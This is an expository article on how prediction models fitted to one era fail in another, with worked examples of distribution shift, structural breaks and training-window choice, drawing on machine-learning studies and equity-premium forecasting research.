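# Local and global fit in prediction models that must work across decades of changing data

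## What do "local" and "global" mean when data span decades?

A prediction model is a rule that estimates an unknown outcome from known inputs. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will soon return, and hydrologists use them to estimate river flow from rainfall. People build the models from past records, some of which now span fifty or a hundred years, and the conditions that produced the data change over that time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 its estimates were double the true figure. Anyone who works with a long record therefore has to choose between fitting one period closely and looking for a single rule that does tolerably well in many.

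### Fitting a model in a world that does not change

To fit a model, an analyst picks a loss, which measures how bad a single prediction is, and a family of candidate rules, such as all straight lines. A common loss is the squared error, which is 9 if the forecast is 12 degrees and the day reaches 15. A computer then searches the family for the rule with the smallest average loss over the past records. For n records (xᵢ, yᵢ), a rule f and a loss ℓ, this average is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

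Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes it as a stand-in for the true risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population the records come from. Nobody can compute the true risk without data on that whole population. The empirical risk is a good stand-in only to the extent that the records resemble future cases.

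Suppose for now that they do. A fitted model will still make errors. Some are noise that no rule could remove, since two farms with the same rainfall can have different harvests. Bias is the part of the error that comes from the family of candidate rules. If harvests rise with rainfall and then fall once the fields flood, no straight line can follow them, even with data from a million more farms. This error is usually called misspecification, meaning that no rule in the family matches the true relation. A more flexible family, such as curves instead of lines, reduces it.

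Variance comes from the sample. Two analysts who each visit thirty farms in the same region will fit different curves, because each curve partly reflects chance features of its own thirty farms. This variance shrinks as records accumulate and grows as the family becomes more flexible. For squared error, expected loss equals noise plus squared bias plus variance. The choice of family therefore depends on the amount of data. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, start from the expectation that low-variance methods do best on small samples and low-bias methods on large ones, which hold enough detail for a flexible rule to use.

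### What a random split takes for granted

A low loss on the records used to fit a model proves little, since a flexible enough model can memorise them. Analysts therefore hold some records back and measure the loss out-of-sample, on data not used to fit or choose the model. The most common way is to shuffle all the records and set aside a portion, say a fifth.

When data span decades, shuffling the records before splitting them gives the training and test sets the same mixture of years, so a model tested on a record from 1987 has trained on many from 1986 and 1988. The test score estimates the error on another record from that mixture. It also estimates next year's error only if all the records, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution, meaning that each combination of inputs and outcome keeps the same probability throughout.

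Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, add that shuffling data discards information. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled it so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. This erased the evidence of which features stay the same from one writer to the next. Shuffling the years of a long record likewise erases the evidence of which features stay the same over time.

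The assumption can hide a large error. Yao and colleagues trained a standard classifier to label American high-school yearbook portraits as male or female, using pictures from 1930 up to 1970. It was right 98.0% of the time on held-out portraits from the same years, but 79.5% of the time on portraits from after 1970. They attributed the drop to the change in distribution. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) caution in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that such gaps may arise simply because later data are harder to classify. When they plotted the portraits' features decade by decade, the two classes were well separated in 1955–1964 and overlapped more and more afterwards. The cause matters in practice because newer training data can correct an outdated model but cannot make ambiguous pictures clear.

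### Eras and the kinds of shift

An era is a stretch of time within which an analyst treats the data as coming from one distribution. Research on data streams uses the same idea. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) assumes independent draws from one distribution within a single "concept", but not across concepts. Eras are a convenient simplification, and the real world rarely has clear boundaries between them. An electricity company might treat the years before home air conditioning as one era and the years after as another, although households bought their units over decades.

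The training window is the span of past data that an analyst uses to fit a model, for example the last ten years. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops its oldest year whenever a new one arrives, while an expanding window keeps all the earlier years.

Data from different eras show distribution shift, which is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y. That distribution factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). The named kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

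In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation P(y | x) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Pictures taken in rain or snow are unfamiliar to the detector, but what counts as a car has not changed.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the inputs that go with a given outcome look the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector fitted in August to chest X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom have the disease. By January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia is more common in winter, but it looks the same on an X-ray in both months.

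Concept shift is a change in the relation P(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example. After psychiatrists revise them, a patient with the same symptoms may receive a different diagnosis.

Label shift usually meets the definition of concept shift as well, because a change in how common a disease is also changes P(y | x). Suppose that half of all pneumonia patients cough, that 5% of other patients do, and that neither figure ever changes. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 1%. If 5% have it, the probability is about 34%. Label shift still has a separate name because it is easier to correct. Under some further conditions, the method of Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new prevalence from the model's own predictions on new patients, without any new diagnoses, and then correct the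 model. New diagnoses are needed when the meaning of the symptoms has changed.

The names for these shifts vary between fields. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as names for label shift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls covariate shift "virtual drift" and a change in P(y | x) "real drift". "Concept drift" often means any change in the joint distribution, as it does for Barboza and colleagues. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that the different kinds of shift tend to occur together in real records.

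No method can guard against every possible shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. Predicting across eras therefore requires some assumption about what stays the same.

### Breaks, drift and regimes that return

Shifts also differ in timing. A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, when new market regulations take effect, customers and firms may start responding differently to the same prices. Records from before the break, however numerous, describe a relation that no longer exists.

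Gradual drift happens in small steps. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of slow changes in temperature and rainfall that alter what farmland produces. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) subdivides this class. It uses "gradual" for a period in which an old and a new source of data are both active, and "incremental" for a series of many sources, each so close to the last that the change shows only over a long time. Incremental drift is especially easy to miss in records that span decades, because each year may look like the year before it even though 2020 may look nothing like 1960.

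Other changes reverse and later recur. Spending rises every holiday season and then falls back. Droughts and recessions also end and return, over longer spans. When an old regime returns, the records from it become useful again, so an analyst who discarded them has lost the best guide to the present. But a temporary regime can look identical to a lasting break on the day it begins.

Whether a recurring pattern counts as shift depends on how the analyst frames the data. Winter is a new distribution for a weather model fitted only to autumn data. If the model is instead fitted to thirty full years and takes the month as an input, winter is part of a distribution that may be quite stable.

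### Local models and global models

A local model is fitted to a single era or a short window, with the aim of doing best there. A global model is a single model that has to serve all the eras in a long record. Forecasters also use the two terms to describe how a method handles many series, rather than many eras. In this usage, which *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) follows, a local method fits separate parameters to each series, such as the sales of each product in a shop, and a global method fits one set of parameters to all of them.

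A local model is fitted to few records, so its estimation variance is high. A global model uses many more records, but some of them describe conditions that no longer hold, and these pull the fit away from the present. The resulting error, called drift bias, comes from training on past data that differ from the data to be predicted. It would not occur if conditions never changed, and more data of the same quality could then only help.

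### Three goals that select different models

Whether a local or a global model is better depends on what the analyst wants to minimise, and discussions of long records often fail to distinguish three aims. Here R(t) is a model's expected loss in era t, and the record covers eras 1 to T.

One aim is to minimize error in the next period, R(T+1). Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) explicitly adopt this aim in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, so past data matter to them only as far as they help with that period. Another aim is to minimize average error over all the eras on record. The last is to minimize error in the worst era, which is the largest R(t). Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) study this aim in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* for data from several "environments", a term they use to include time periods.

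An invented example shows how the three aims differ. A household's daily electricity use averages 10 units in each of the first three decades, 30 in the fourth and 25 in the fifth. The model must predict the same number for every day, and the loss is the squared error. The scores below for three candidate predictions leave out day-to-day noise, which would add the same amount to every score.

| Prediction | Next era, if use stays at 25 | Average over the five eras | Worst era |
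|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 64 | **76** | 169 |
| 20 | 25 | 85 | **100** |
| 25 | **0** | 140 | 225 |

Each prediction has the lowest loss on only one of the three measures. The local model's prediction, 25, has zero loss in the next era but the highest loss on the other two measures. That zero loss assumes the household will use 25 units in the next era. If the household goes back to 10 units, the losses in the next era become 49, 100 and 225, and the prediction with the best long-run average has the lowest loss.

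Ordinary fitting averages over records rather than eras, so an era with more records counts for more. If a smart meter in the fifth decade supplied ten times as many readings as came from each of the other decades, the pooled fit would move from 17 to about 22. Since record-keeping tends to improve, a model fitted to "all of history" may depend heavily on recent data.

On real data, too, the method with the best average can differ from the one that does best in its worst period. Yao and colleagues tested thirteen training methods on the yearbook portraits from after 1970. The best average accuracy, 84.3%, came from a method that averages a network's parameters over the course of training, but its accuracy fell to 67.9% in its worst period. Plain fine-tuning, which keeps training one network on each new batch of years, averaged only 82.0% but had the best worst period, at 69.6%. The difference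 was larger for predicting deaths in hospital. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the method with the best average scored 78.0 and fell to 64.8 in its worst period, while another averaged 76.9 and never fell below 71.4. These rankings are uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs, and the standard method's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 6 points on the portraits and 9 on the hospital data. The results illustrate how the choice of goal can change the choice of model, but they are too noisy to justify recommending a method.

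Freni and colleagues show that the noisiest environment, here an era, can dominate the worst-era goal. Suppose a faulty meter in one of the household's early decades added 300 to the expected squared error of any prediction for that decade. The prediction with the lowest worst-era loss would drop from 20 to 12.5, although the household's habits would be the same. One remedy is to replace each era's loss with its regret, which is the loss minus that of the best model for that era. The meter's added error then cancels out, and the answer returns to 20. But calculating regret requires working out how well each era could have been predicted, which is hard for a short era with few records.

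## Why does a model tuned to one period fail in another?

A local model's error in another era depends on which inputs occur there and how they relate to the outcomes. Let m(x) be the average outcome in the new era among cases with input x. For squared error, the expected loss of a rule f in that era is

noise + average of (f(x) − m(x))²,

where the average runs over the new era's inputs. The loss can rise simply because outcomes have become noisier, which no rule could prevent. Otherwise it rises because the rule is further from the true relation at the inputs that now occur. Five causes can produce that distance. They call for different remedies, but a rising error looks much the same under all five.

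### The relation changes

Suppose an electricity company finds that households use 3 extra units a day for each degree below 15. Most of them then insulate their homes, and the figure falls to 1 unit. On a day at 5 degrees, the old rule predicts 30 extra units, but households use 10. The company needs records from after the insulation to correct the rule.

A relation can appear to change because nobody recorded one of the inputs. If the company knew which homes had insulation, it could use one rule for both eras, with 3 units per degree for uninsulated homes and 1 for insulated ones. Only the mix of homes would have changed. Recording insulation makes a global model possible, provided the old data include at least some insulated homes.

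### The inputs move away from where the model was accurate

A model can also fail when the relation between input and output never changes. Suppose y = x² in every era, with no noise, and an analyst fits straight lines. In the first era the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, which is (1/4 − 1/6) / (1/3 − 1/4) = 1. The line passes through the average point (1/2, 1/3), so it is y = x − 1/6. Its typical error in that era is only about 0.07.

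In a later era the inputs range from 2 to 3. At x = 2.5, the line fitted to the earlier era predicts about 2.33, but the true value is 6.25. A line fitted to the later era has slope 5 and predicts well there, but at x = 0.5 it predicts −3.67 when the true value is 0.25. A global line, fitted to both eras equally, has slope 3.

| Line fitted to inputs from | Slope | Mean squared error, 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, 2 to 3 |
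|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.0056 | 17.3 |
| 2 to 3 | 5 | 17.3 | 0.0056 |
| Both | 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In each era, the global line's error is about 60 times that of the line fitted to that era and about one-fiftieth that of the line fitted to the other era. The underlying problem is misspecification, since no straight line matches the curve. If the analyst's family of rules included x², one rule would predict both eras without error. But the first era's data give little reason to choose that family, because many curves nearly coincide between 0 and 1 even though they are far apart at 2.5.

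Slopes that differ between periods are weak evidence that the relation between x and y changed, because a single curve can be steeper over one range of x than over another. An analyst who saw only the local slopes in this example, 1 and 5, might mistake such a curve for a relation that had become five times as strong. Inputs that occur in both periods provide better evidence, because the analyst can check whether the same x still goes with the same average y. The two ranges in this example do not overlap, so the data alone could not show whether the relation changed.

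### Some features are informative only for a while

Fitting favours features that predict the outcome in the training data, whether or not they will keep doing so. For example, a classifier might have to label portraits as male or female using either hair length or face shape, but not both. If hair length gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training period and face shape 85%, the fitted model will use hair length. Fashions then change, and the accuracy of hair length falls to 60%, while that of face shape stays at 85%. A model that used face shape would have been 10 percentage points less accurate at first and 25 points more accurate later.

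Strictly speaking, this is also a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, but here the old data already contained a rule that would have lasted. The analyst could have chosen that rule by accepting lower accuracy, but had no way to tell from a single period which of the two features would last.

### What a century of portraits can show

Holzinger and Colletti tested whether some kinds of neural network are more prone to this than others. They used 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025. For each cutoff date, they trained every model on all the data up to that date, then scored it on every period before and after. They summarised the resulting cross-period matrix by the average score on held-out data from the last training period, the average score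 over all later periods, and the difference between the two, which they call decay.

For the portraits, they trained four families of network, each in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron treats the picture as a plain list of pixel values, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so it can detect a local pattern wherever it appears. A residual network is a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, which make deep versions easier to train. A vision Transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns how much weight to give the other patches when processing each one. They also took nine "frozen encoders", networks that other researchers had trained on large image collections, and fitted only a simple classifier to their outputs.

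| Family | Accuracy in own period (%) | Accuracy in later years (%) | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87–93 | 75–79 | 12–14 |
| Residual | 87–90 | 75–76 | 12–14 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69–86 | 62–73 | 7–13 |
| Vision Transformer | 68–76 | 60–66 | 8–10 |
| Frozen encoders | 66–80 | 58–71 | 8–10 |

The convolutional and residual networks were the most accurate in their own period and also lost the most points afterwards. The smallest perceptron lost the least, 7.1 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the same property makes a network accurate in its own period and less accurate later. In their view, the convolutional networks pick up sharp local details, which are the most specific to the period. They support this with maps of the pixels to which each network's output was most sensitive. When they moved the cutoff from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network's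 sensitivity narrowed from the cheeks and mouth to the eyes, while the perceptron's stayed spread over the whole frame, including the background.

The same figures also support a more favorable reading of the convolutional and residual networks, which were all still more accurate in later years than any model from the other families, although their lead had shrunk. A model that starts near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, can lose only a few points before it is no better than guessing. The smallest perceptron started about 19 points above guessing and lost 37% of that advantage, while the largest convolutional network started about 43 points above and lost 32%. The frozen encoder with the smallest decay in points lost half of its advantage.

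Averages over all cutoffs also hide large differences between cutoffs. Among models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 17, although the convolutional networks lost more overall. Every model family trained through 1978 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, which suggests that portraits from the late 1970s were unusually hard to classify. Measured decay therefore reflects both the ageing of a model and the difficulty of the years after its cutoff.

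Holzinger and Colletti also plotted accuracy against the time gap between the training and test data. The curves for the different model families converge and cross, and at the longest gaps every model's accuracy is close to chance. But only models with the earliest training cutoffs can be tested on data from a century later, and those trained through 1905 had so few training portraits that their accuracy was at chance even at the shortest gaps. The results at the longest gaps are therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained model's accuracy would change over a hundred years.

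On the Amazon reviews, models predicted the star rating from the text and were scored by mean squared error, with each star rating counting equally. All the trained families used the outputs of the same frozen language encoder, RoBERTa. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, and Transformers had the lowest errors in their own period, at best 0.68 and 0.69. Simple networks that average the words and ignore their order had errors of about 0.76. In later periods, the recurrent networks' error grew the most, by 0.106 to 0.128, while the simple networks' grew by 0.075 to 0.089. The small Transformer still had the lowest error in later periods, 0.776, compared with 0.834 to 0.848 for the simple networks.

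The order reversed for one family of models, the recurrent networks, when the training history was very short. After training only on reviews from the first half of 2014, they had an average error of 1.10 on later reviews, against 0.99 for the simple networks. With data through the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks had the lower error again, at 0.79 against 0.82. Lack of data may explain the early failure just as well as period-specific wording does.

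There was almost no trade-off on the scientific abstracts. Models assigned papers to seven subject categories, and the score was the chance, averaged over categories, that a model ranks a paper from the category above one from outside it. The trained families all scored between about 97% and 98% in their own period and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points later. Most frozen encoders lost similar amounts, but two lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. DeBERTa-v3, which lost 6.5, was the steadiest of all the models on the Amazon reviews, so an encoder that is stable on one task may not be stable on another.

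All the results with frozen encoders overstate how well a model could have forecast in the past. Other researchers trained the encoders recently, on recent pictures and text, so an encoder used in a forecast "from 2000" has already learned from later decades. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the stability on the abstracts to this earlier exposure. They also caution that the families differ in size as well as design, that the smallest perceptron, convolutional and residual networks decayed less than their larger versions, and that they ran no formal significance tests.

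This evidence narrows down the causes. A reaction to the predictor cannot explain the losses, because high-school seniors did not choose their hairstyles in response to a classifier. Lucky settings are also an unlikely explanation, because the training length was fixed in advance and the starting accuracy was measured on held-out portraits. The remaining candidates are a changed relation between inputs and labels, shifting inputs, and short-lived features, and the experiment cannot separate them. The pixel maps show which parts of a portrait a network responds to, but not whether those parts became less predictive. One could test this by covering the eyes or hair in every portrait and retraining. If accuracy then decayed less, short-lived features would be a more likely cause.

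### Choosing settings on one period rewards luck

A model can fail in a later period even if nothing in the world has changed. Suppose an analyst tests 100 independent trading rules on fifty years of data, and none of them has any real value. Suppose also that, by chance, their measured gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year. The best rule will appear to earn about 5 points a year, because the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected gain over the next fifty years is zero.

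The same happens when the analyst chooses which inputs to use, how flexible the model should be or how many years to train on. Each option's score reflects both its real merit and luck, so choosing the option with the best score favours those that were lucky. The analyst can correct for the number of options tried if someone has kept count.

Testing a model on held-out records from the same period only partly protects against overfitting to that period. If a rule did well because of one oil crisis, a random sample of days from that decade will include days from the same crisis. Fifty years of daily prices cover more than 12,000 trading days but only a handful of crises, so a rule about crises rests on a very small sample.

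### People react to the predictor

People's reactions to a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth 110 in a year, a return of 10%. If investors learn of a signal that identifies such shares, they will buy them and push up the price. Once the price reaches 105, the return is below 5%, and the signal has become weaker because investors acted on it. Reactions can also help a prediction come true, as when news of a coming fuel shortage sends drivers to fill their tanks.

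McLean and Pontiff (2013), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated this effect from luck. They took 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict differences in stock returns, and measured the returns from trading on each in different periods. Compared with returns in the original study's sample, returns were 26% lower outside that sample and 58% lower after publication. Luck in the original sample should not carry over to other data, so McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26% to data mining. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who had read the research.

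That last step assumes that nothing else reduced returns more after publication than before it. But trading costs have fallen over the decades, which could weaken even unpublished signals. Some of the supporting evidence is also ambiguous. Returns fell most for the variables with the highest original returns, which would happen if investors pursued the most profitable signals, but also if the highest returns owed the most to luck. Two other findings favour the trading explanation because luck alone does not explain them. Returns were higher where the stocks were risky and hard to trade, which would deter investors from exploiting the signal. And after a variable was published, the returns from trading on it moved more closely with those of other published variables, as they would if the same investors were trading on all of them.

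Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give more weight to luck. They studied the fall in the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average excess return divided by its volatility. Year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in that fall across signals, and each later year of publication added 5 percentage points to the loss. This fits both causes, because later researchers could try more signals on the same records and more money was available to trade on whatever they published. But the other important variables, which were the number of operations needed to calculate a signal and two measures of how sensitive its original performance was, suggested overfitting. A more complicated signal gives researchers more settings to adjust, but it is less clear why it would attract more investors. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that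 differ between signals.

### Forecasting the stock market as a whole

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Researchers have proposed dozens of variables that might predict it, such as dividends relative to share prices. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007; printed in 2008) tested the best known of them with data up to 2005, in some cases from as early as 1872. Its basic model is a straight line, premium(t) = a + b·x(t−1) + error, in which last year's value of the variable x predicts this year's premium.

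They tested each variable in two ways. For the in-sample test, they fitted the line to the whole record and checked whether the slope b differed reliably from zero. For the out-of-sample test, they repeated the forecast year by year, using only data available at the time, and compared it with the plain average of past premiums. They scored the result as R², roughly one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to that of the average. A negative score means an investor would have done better with the average.

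In the annual data, twelve models were insignificant even in-sample, and five were significant. Of those five, only the model based on the share of new corporate finance raised as equity was also significantly better than the average out-of-sample. Its advantage came from the oil crisis of 1973–75, and over the thirty years to 2005 its out-of-sample R² was −15%. A model that used nearly all the variables at once had the best in-sample fit of the five, with an R² of 14%, but its out-of-sample R² was −139%. Welch and Goyal also tried choosing, each year, the combination of variables with the lowest forecast errors so far, but the out-of-sample R² was still −22.5%.

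Small samples alone cannot explain these failures. The out-of-sample test uses an expanding window, so estimates should improve as data accumulate, and the worst forecasts should come early. Welch and Goyal found that the early forecasts were good and the late ones bad. They also simulated data in which the ratio of companies' book value to market value predicted the premium with constant strength. The simulated forecasts never did as badly as the real ones. This is evidence against a stable relation of the strength they estimated, but it does not show whether a real relation disappeared or the early success was luck.

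A model can also look more accurate than it is because it was built with data from after the forecast. In another of Welch and Goyal's comparisons, a variable built from consumption, wealth and income had an out-of-sample R² of 17% when its coefficients were estimated from the full record, but −4% when they were estimated from past data only.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021. They tested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones, taken from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest predicted poorly out-of-sample. That leaves at most nine or ten of the 29. They describe only a small number of variables as still doing reasonably well both in-sample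 and out-of-sample.

The number of variables that hold up seems to depend on the details of the test. Goyal and colleagues wrote in a November 2021 working paper that most variables no longer had in-sample support. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists the results of a draft with data to 2020. In that draft, nine of the 29 newer variables were significant in-sample in at least one test, and three of those nine also predicted significantly better than the historical average out-of-sample. Of the 17 older variables, four were significant in-sample, and two of those, the Treasury-bill rate and the ratio of investment to capital, also did significantly better out-of-sample. The investment ratio had, however, forecast annual premiums badly between 1976 and 2005.

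The draft also gives each coefficient separately for the first and second halves of the record. The coefficient fell from 1.02 to −0.02 for the book-to-market ratio, and from 2.64 to −0.54 for the variable built from consumption, wealth and income. These drops could come from a change in the relation, from a curved relation whose inputs moved, as in the example of y = x², or from chance in the first half. The inputs plausibly moved out of their familiar range in the late 1990s, when share prices rose far above their usual multiple of dividends, but the coefficients are not enough to confirm this.

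Publication cannot have caused the decline in the book-to-market ratio's forecasts, which had been poor since 1975, because the papers that Welch and Goyal cite for the ratio appeared in 1997 and 1998. Investors may, however, have known of the ratio privately before then. McLean and Pontiff could compare many separate publication dates because they studied 97 stock-picking variables, whereas the market as a whole has only one history, dominated by a few episodes.

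The retests are also more informative about the variables that failed than about those that survived. Goyal and colleagues included the original sample periods in their data, and researchers had proposed the variables because they worked in those periods. This overlap gives the variables an advantage, so there is little reason to use one that still fails, and a passing score may come partly from the same years that first made the variable look promising.

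## How much of the past should a model learn from?

Training only on recent data helps a model avoid learning relations that no longer hold, but the smaller sample raises estimation variance. In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) ask whether a forecast of inflation should use the last 30 years of data or the last 10. The better choice depends on how noisy the data are and on whether the underlying relation drifts, breaks suddenly or returns to an earlier state.

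### A mean that drifts steadily

In the simplest case, the model has no inputs and estimates only the present mean of a series. The mean changes by a constant δ each period, and each observation equals that period's mean plus independent noise with variance σ². The estimate is the unweighted average of the last k observations, so k is the length of the training window.

Averaging k independent errors leaves a variance of σ²/k. The newest observation in the window is current and the oldest is k − 1 periods old, so their average age is (k − 1)/2 and the estimate lags the present mean by δ(k − 1)/2. The expected squared error is therefore

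σ²/k + δ²(k − 1)²/4.

The first term is estimation variance, which falls as the window grows, and the second is squared drift bias, which rises. The errors below assume σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, so the mean takes 20 periods to move by as much as the typical noise in one observation.

| Window k | Estimation variance | Squared drift bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
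| 10 | 0.100 | 0.051 | **0.15** |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.226 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 1.501 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 6.126 | 6.14 |

An analyst who averaged 100 observations would do six times worse than one who used only the latest. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives k²(k − 1) = 2σ²/δ², so the best window is roughly (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3). In this example, that approximation gives the cube root of 800, or about 9.3, and the best whole number is 10.

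Because of the cube root, the best window changes proportionally less than the drift. If the mean moved eight times more slowly, the window should be only four times longer. For the same reason, a moderate mistake about the drift adds little error. An analyst who believed the drift was twice or half its true speed would choose a window of about 6 or 15, and the error would rise from 0.15 to between 0.18 and 0.19.

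Inoue and colleagues found that for regression models whose coefficients change smoothly, the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of observations in the whole record. The cube-root rule gives the same result if the total change over the record is fixed, because δ is then proportional to 1/T. If the same period had eight times as many observations, the best window would contain four times as many observations but cover half as many years. The rule does not give the constant of proportionality, so it cannot be used on its own to choose between a 10-year and a 30-year window.

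The window in this example is short partly because the model is an average, which cannot follow a trend. If the drift is steady, a straight line fitted to all 100 observations estimates the present mean with no drift bias and an error of only 0.04. But more flexible models need more data, and *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) points out that older data may add bias.

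### A mean that wanders, and forecasts further ahead

Suppose instead that the mean moves by a random step each period, up or down, with standard deviation δ. The step taken j periods ago is missing from the k − j oldest observations in the window, so it shifts the estimate away from the present mean by (k − j)/k of its size. Squaring these contributions and adding them up gives an expected squared error of

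σ²/k + δ²(k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k).

Random steps partly cancel, so the second term grows roughly as δ²k/3, in proportion to the window rather than to its square. The best window is now about √3 · σ/δ. With the same values as before, the best window is 35 observations instead of 10, and the error is 0.057 instead of 0.15.

A window gives each observation full weight until it drops out, but gradually declining weights are better for a mean that wanders. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) shows that in a long record the best weights shrink by nearly the same factor with each period of age. The factor is 1 + r²/2 − r√(1 + r²/4), where r = δ/σ. In this example it is 0.951, so an observation's weight halves about every 14 periods, and the error falls to 0.049.

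A longer forecast horizon is a reason to shorten the window only if the drift has a persistent direction. If the mean moves steadily and the analyst wants its value h periods from now, the average lags by a further δh. The best window then satisfies k²(k − 1 + 2h) = 2σ²/δ². For a forecast 10 periods ahead, it shrinks from 10 observations to 6, and the error rises to 0.56. If the mean wanders, future steps are as likely to go up as down. They add hδ² to the error whatever the window, so the best window is still 35 observations.

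### A single break

A structural break poses the question differently, because old records do not become gradually worse with age. Suppose the mean jumped by Δ some time ago and has been constant since, and that v₂ observations have arrived after the break. The analyst averages these with v₁ observations from before it. If a is the share of old observations in the window, the estimate is off by aΔ on average. The window contains v₂/(1 − a) observations in total, so the expected squared error is

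σ²(1 − a)/v₂ + a²Δ².

The best share of old data is a = σ²/(2v₂Δ²). If using all the old data would give a smaller share than this, the analyst should use all of it.

With σ = 1, Δ = 0.3 and 10 new observations, the error is lowest when old observations make up 56% of the sample, which means adding 12 or 13 of them. The error is then 0.072, compared with 0.100 for the new data alone, so adding old data from the wrong regime removes more than a quarter of the error. The best number of old observations changes as new data arrive. The table assumes that 100 old observations are available.

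| New observations | Best number of old ones | Error, new only | Error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 100 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 12 or 13 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

Just after a small break, the analyst should keep all the old data, then drop most of it as new data accumulate. Neither a fixed-length rolling window nor an expanding window does this.

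When the break is larger (Δ = 1) and there are 10 new observations, the analyst should drop the old data. The best share of old data in the sample is only 5%, or about half an observation. Adding one old observation would lower the error from 0.100 to 0.099, but adding two would raise it to 0.111 and adding all 100 to 0.84.

That advice holds for a window, which counts every observation equally. Pesaran and colleagues show that if the analyst can choose the weights freely, it is best to give all observations before the break one weight and all those after it a higher one. For Δ = 0.3, with 100 old and 10 new observations, each old observation should get a tenth of the weight of a new one. This reduces the error to 0.050, compared with 0.072 for the best window. Even for Δ = 1, small weights on the old data reduce the error to 0.091. The old data help because the average of 100 observations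 is precise, though somewhat biased, and giving it some weight makes the estimate less noisy than one based on the new observations alone.

If the data contain several breaks, the newest regime does not have to get the highest weight. For example, if the mean is 0 now, was 1 in the previous regime and was −1 in the one before that, the errors from the two older regimes can cancel. This works only if the analyst knows the sizes of the breaks fairly well.

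### Breaks in a model with inputs

Most prediction models have inputs, and a break can change some of their coefficients and not others. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, published in a journal in 2007, extended the trade-off to linear regression. For a window that starts at observation m, they write the expected squared error of the next forecast as

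σ₂²(1 + B + E),

where σ₂² is the noise variance after the break. The 1 stands for the noise in the next outcome, which no window can remove. B is the squared bias from records that predate the break, and E is the error from estimating the coefficients with a limited sample. Starting the window earlier never reduces B. It reduces E as long as the old data are no noisier than the new.

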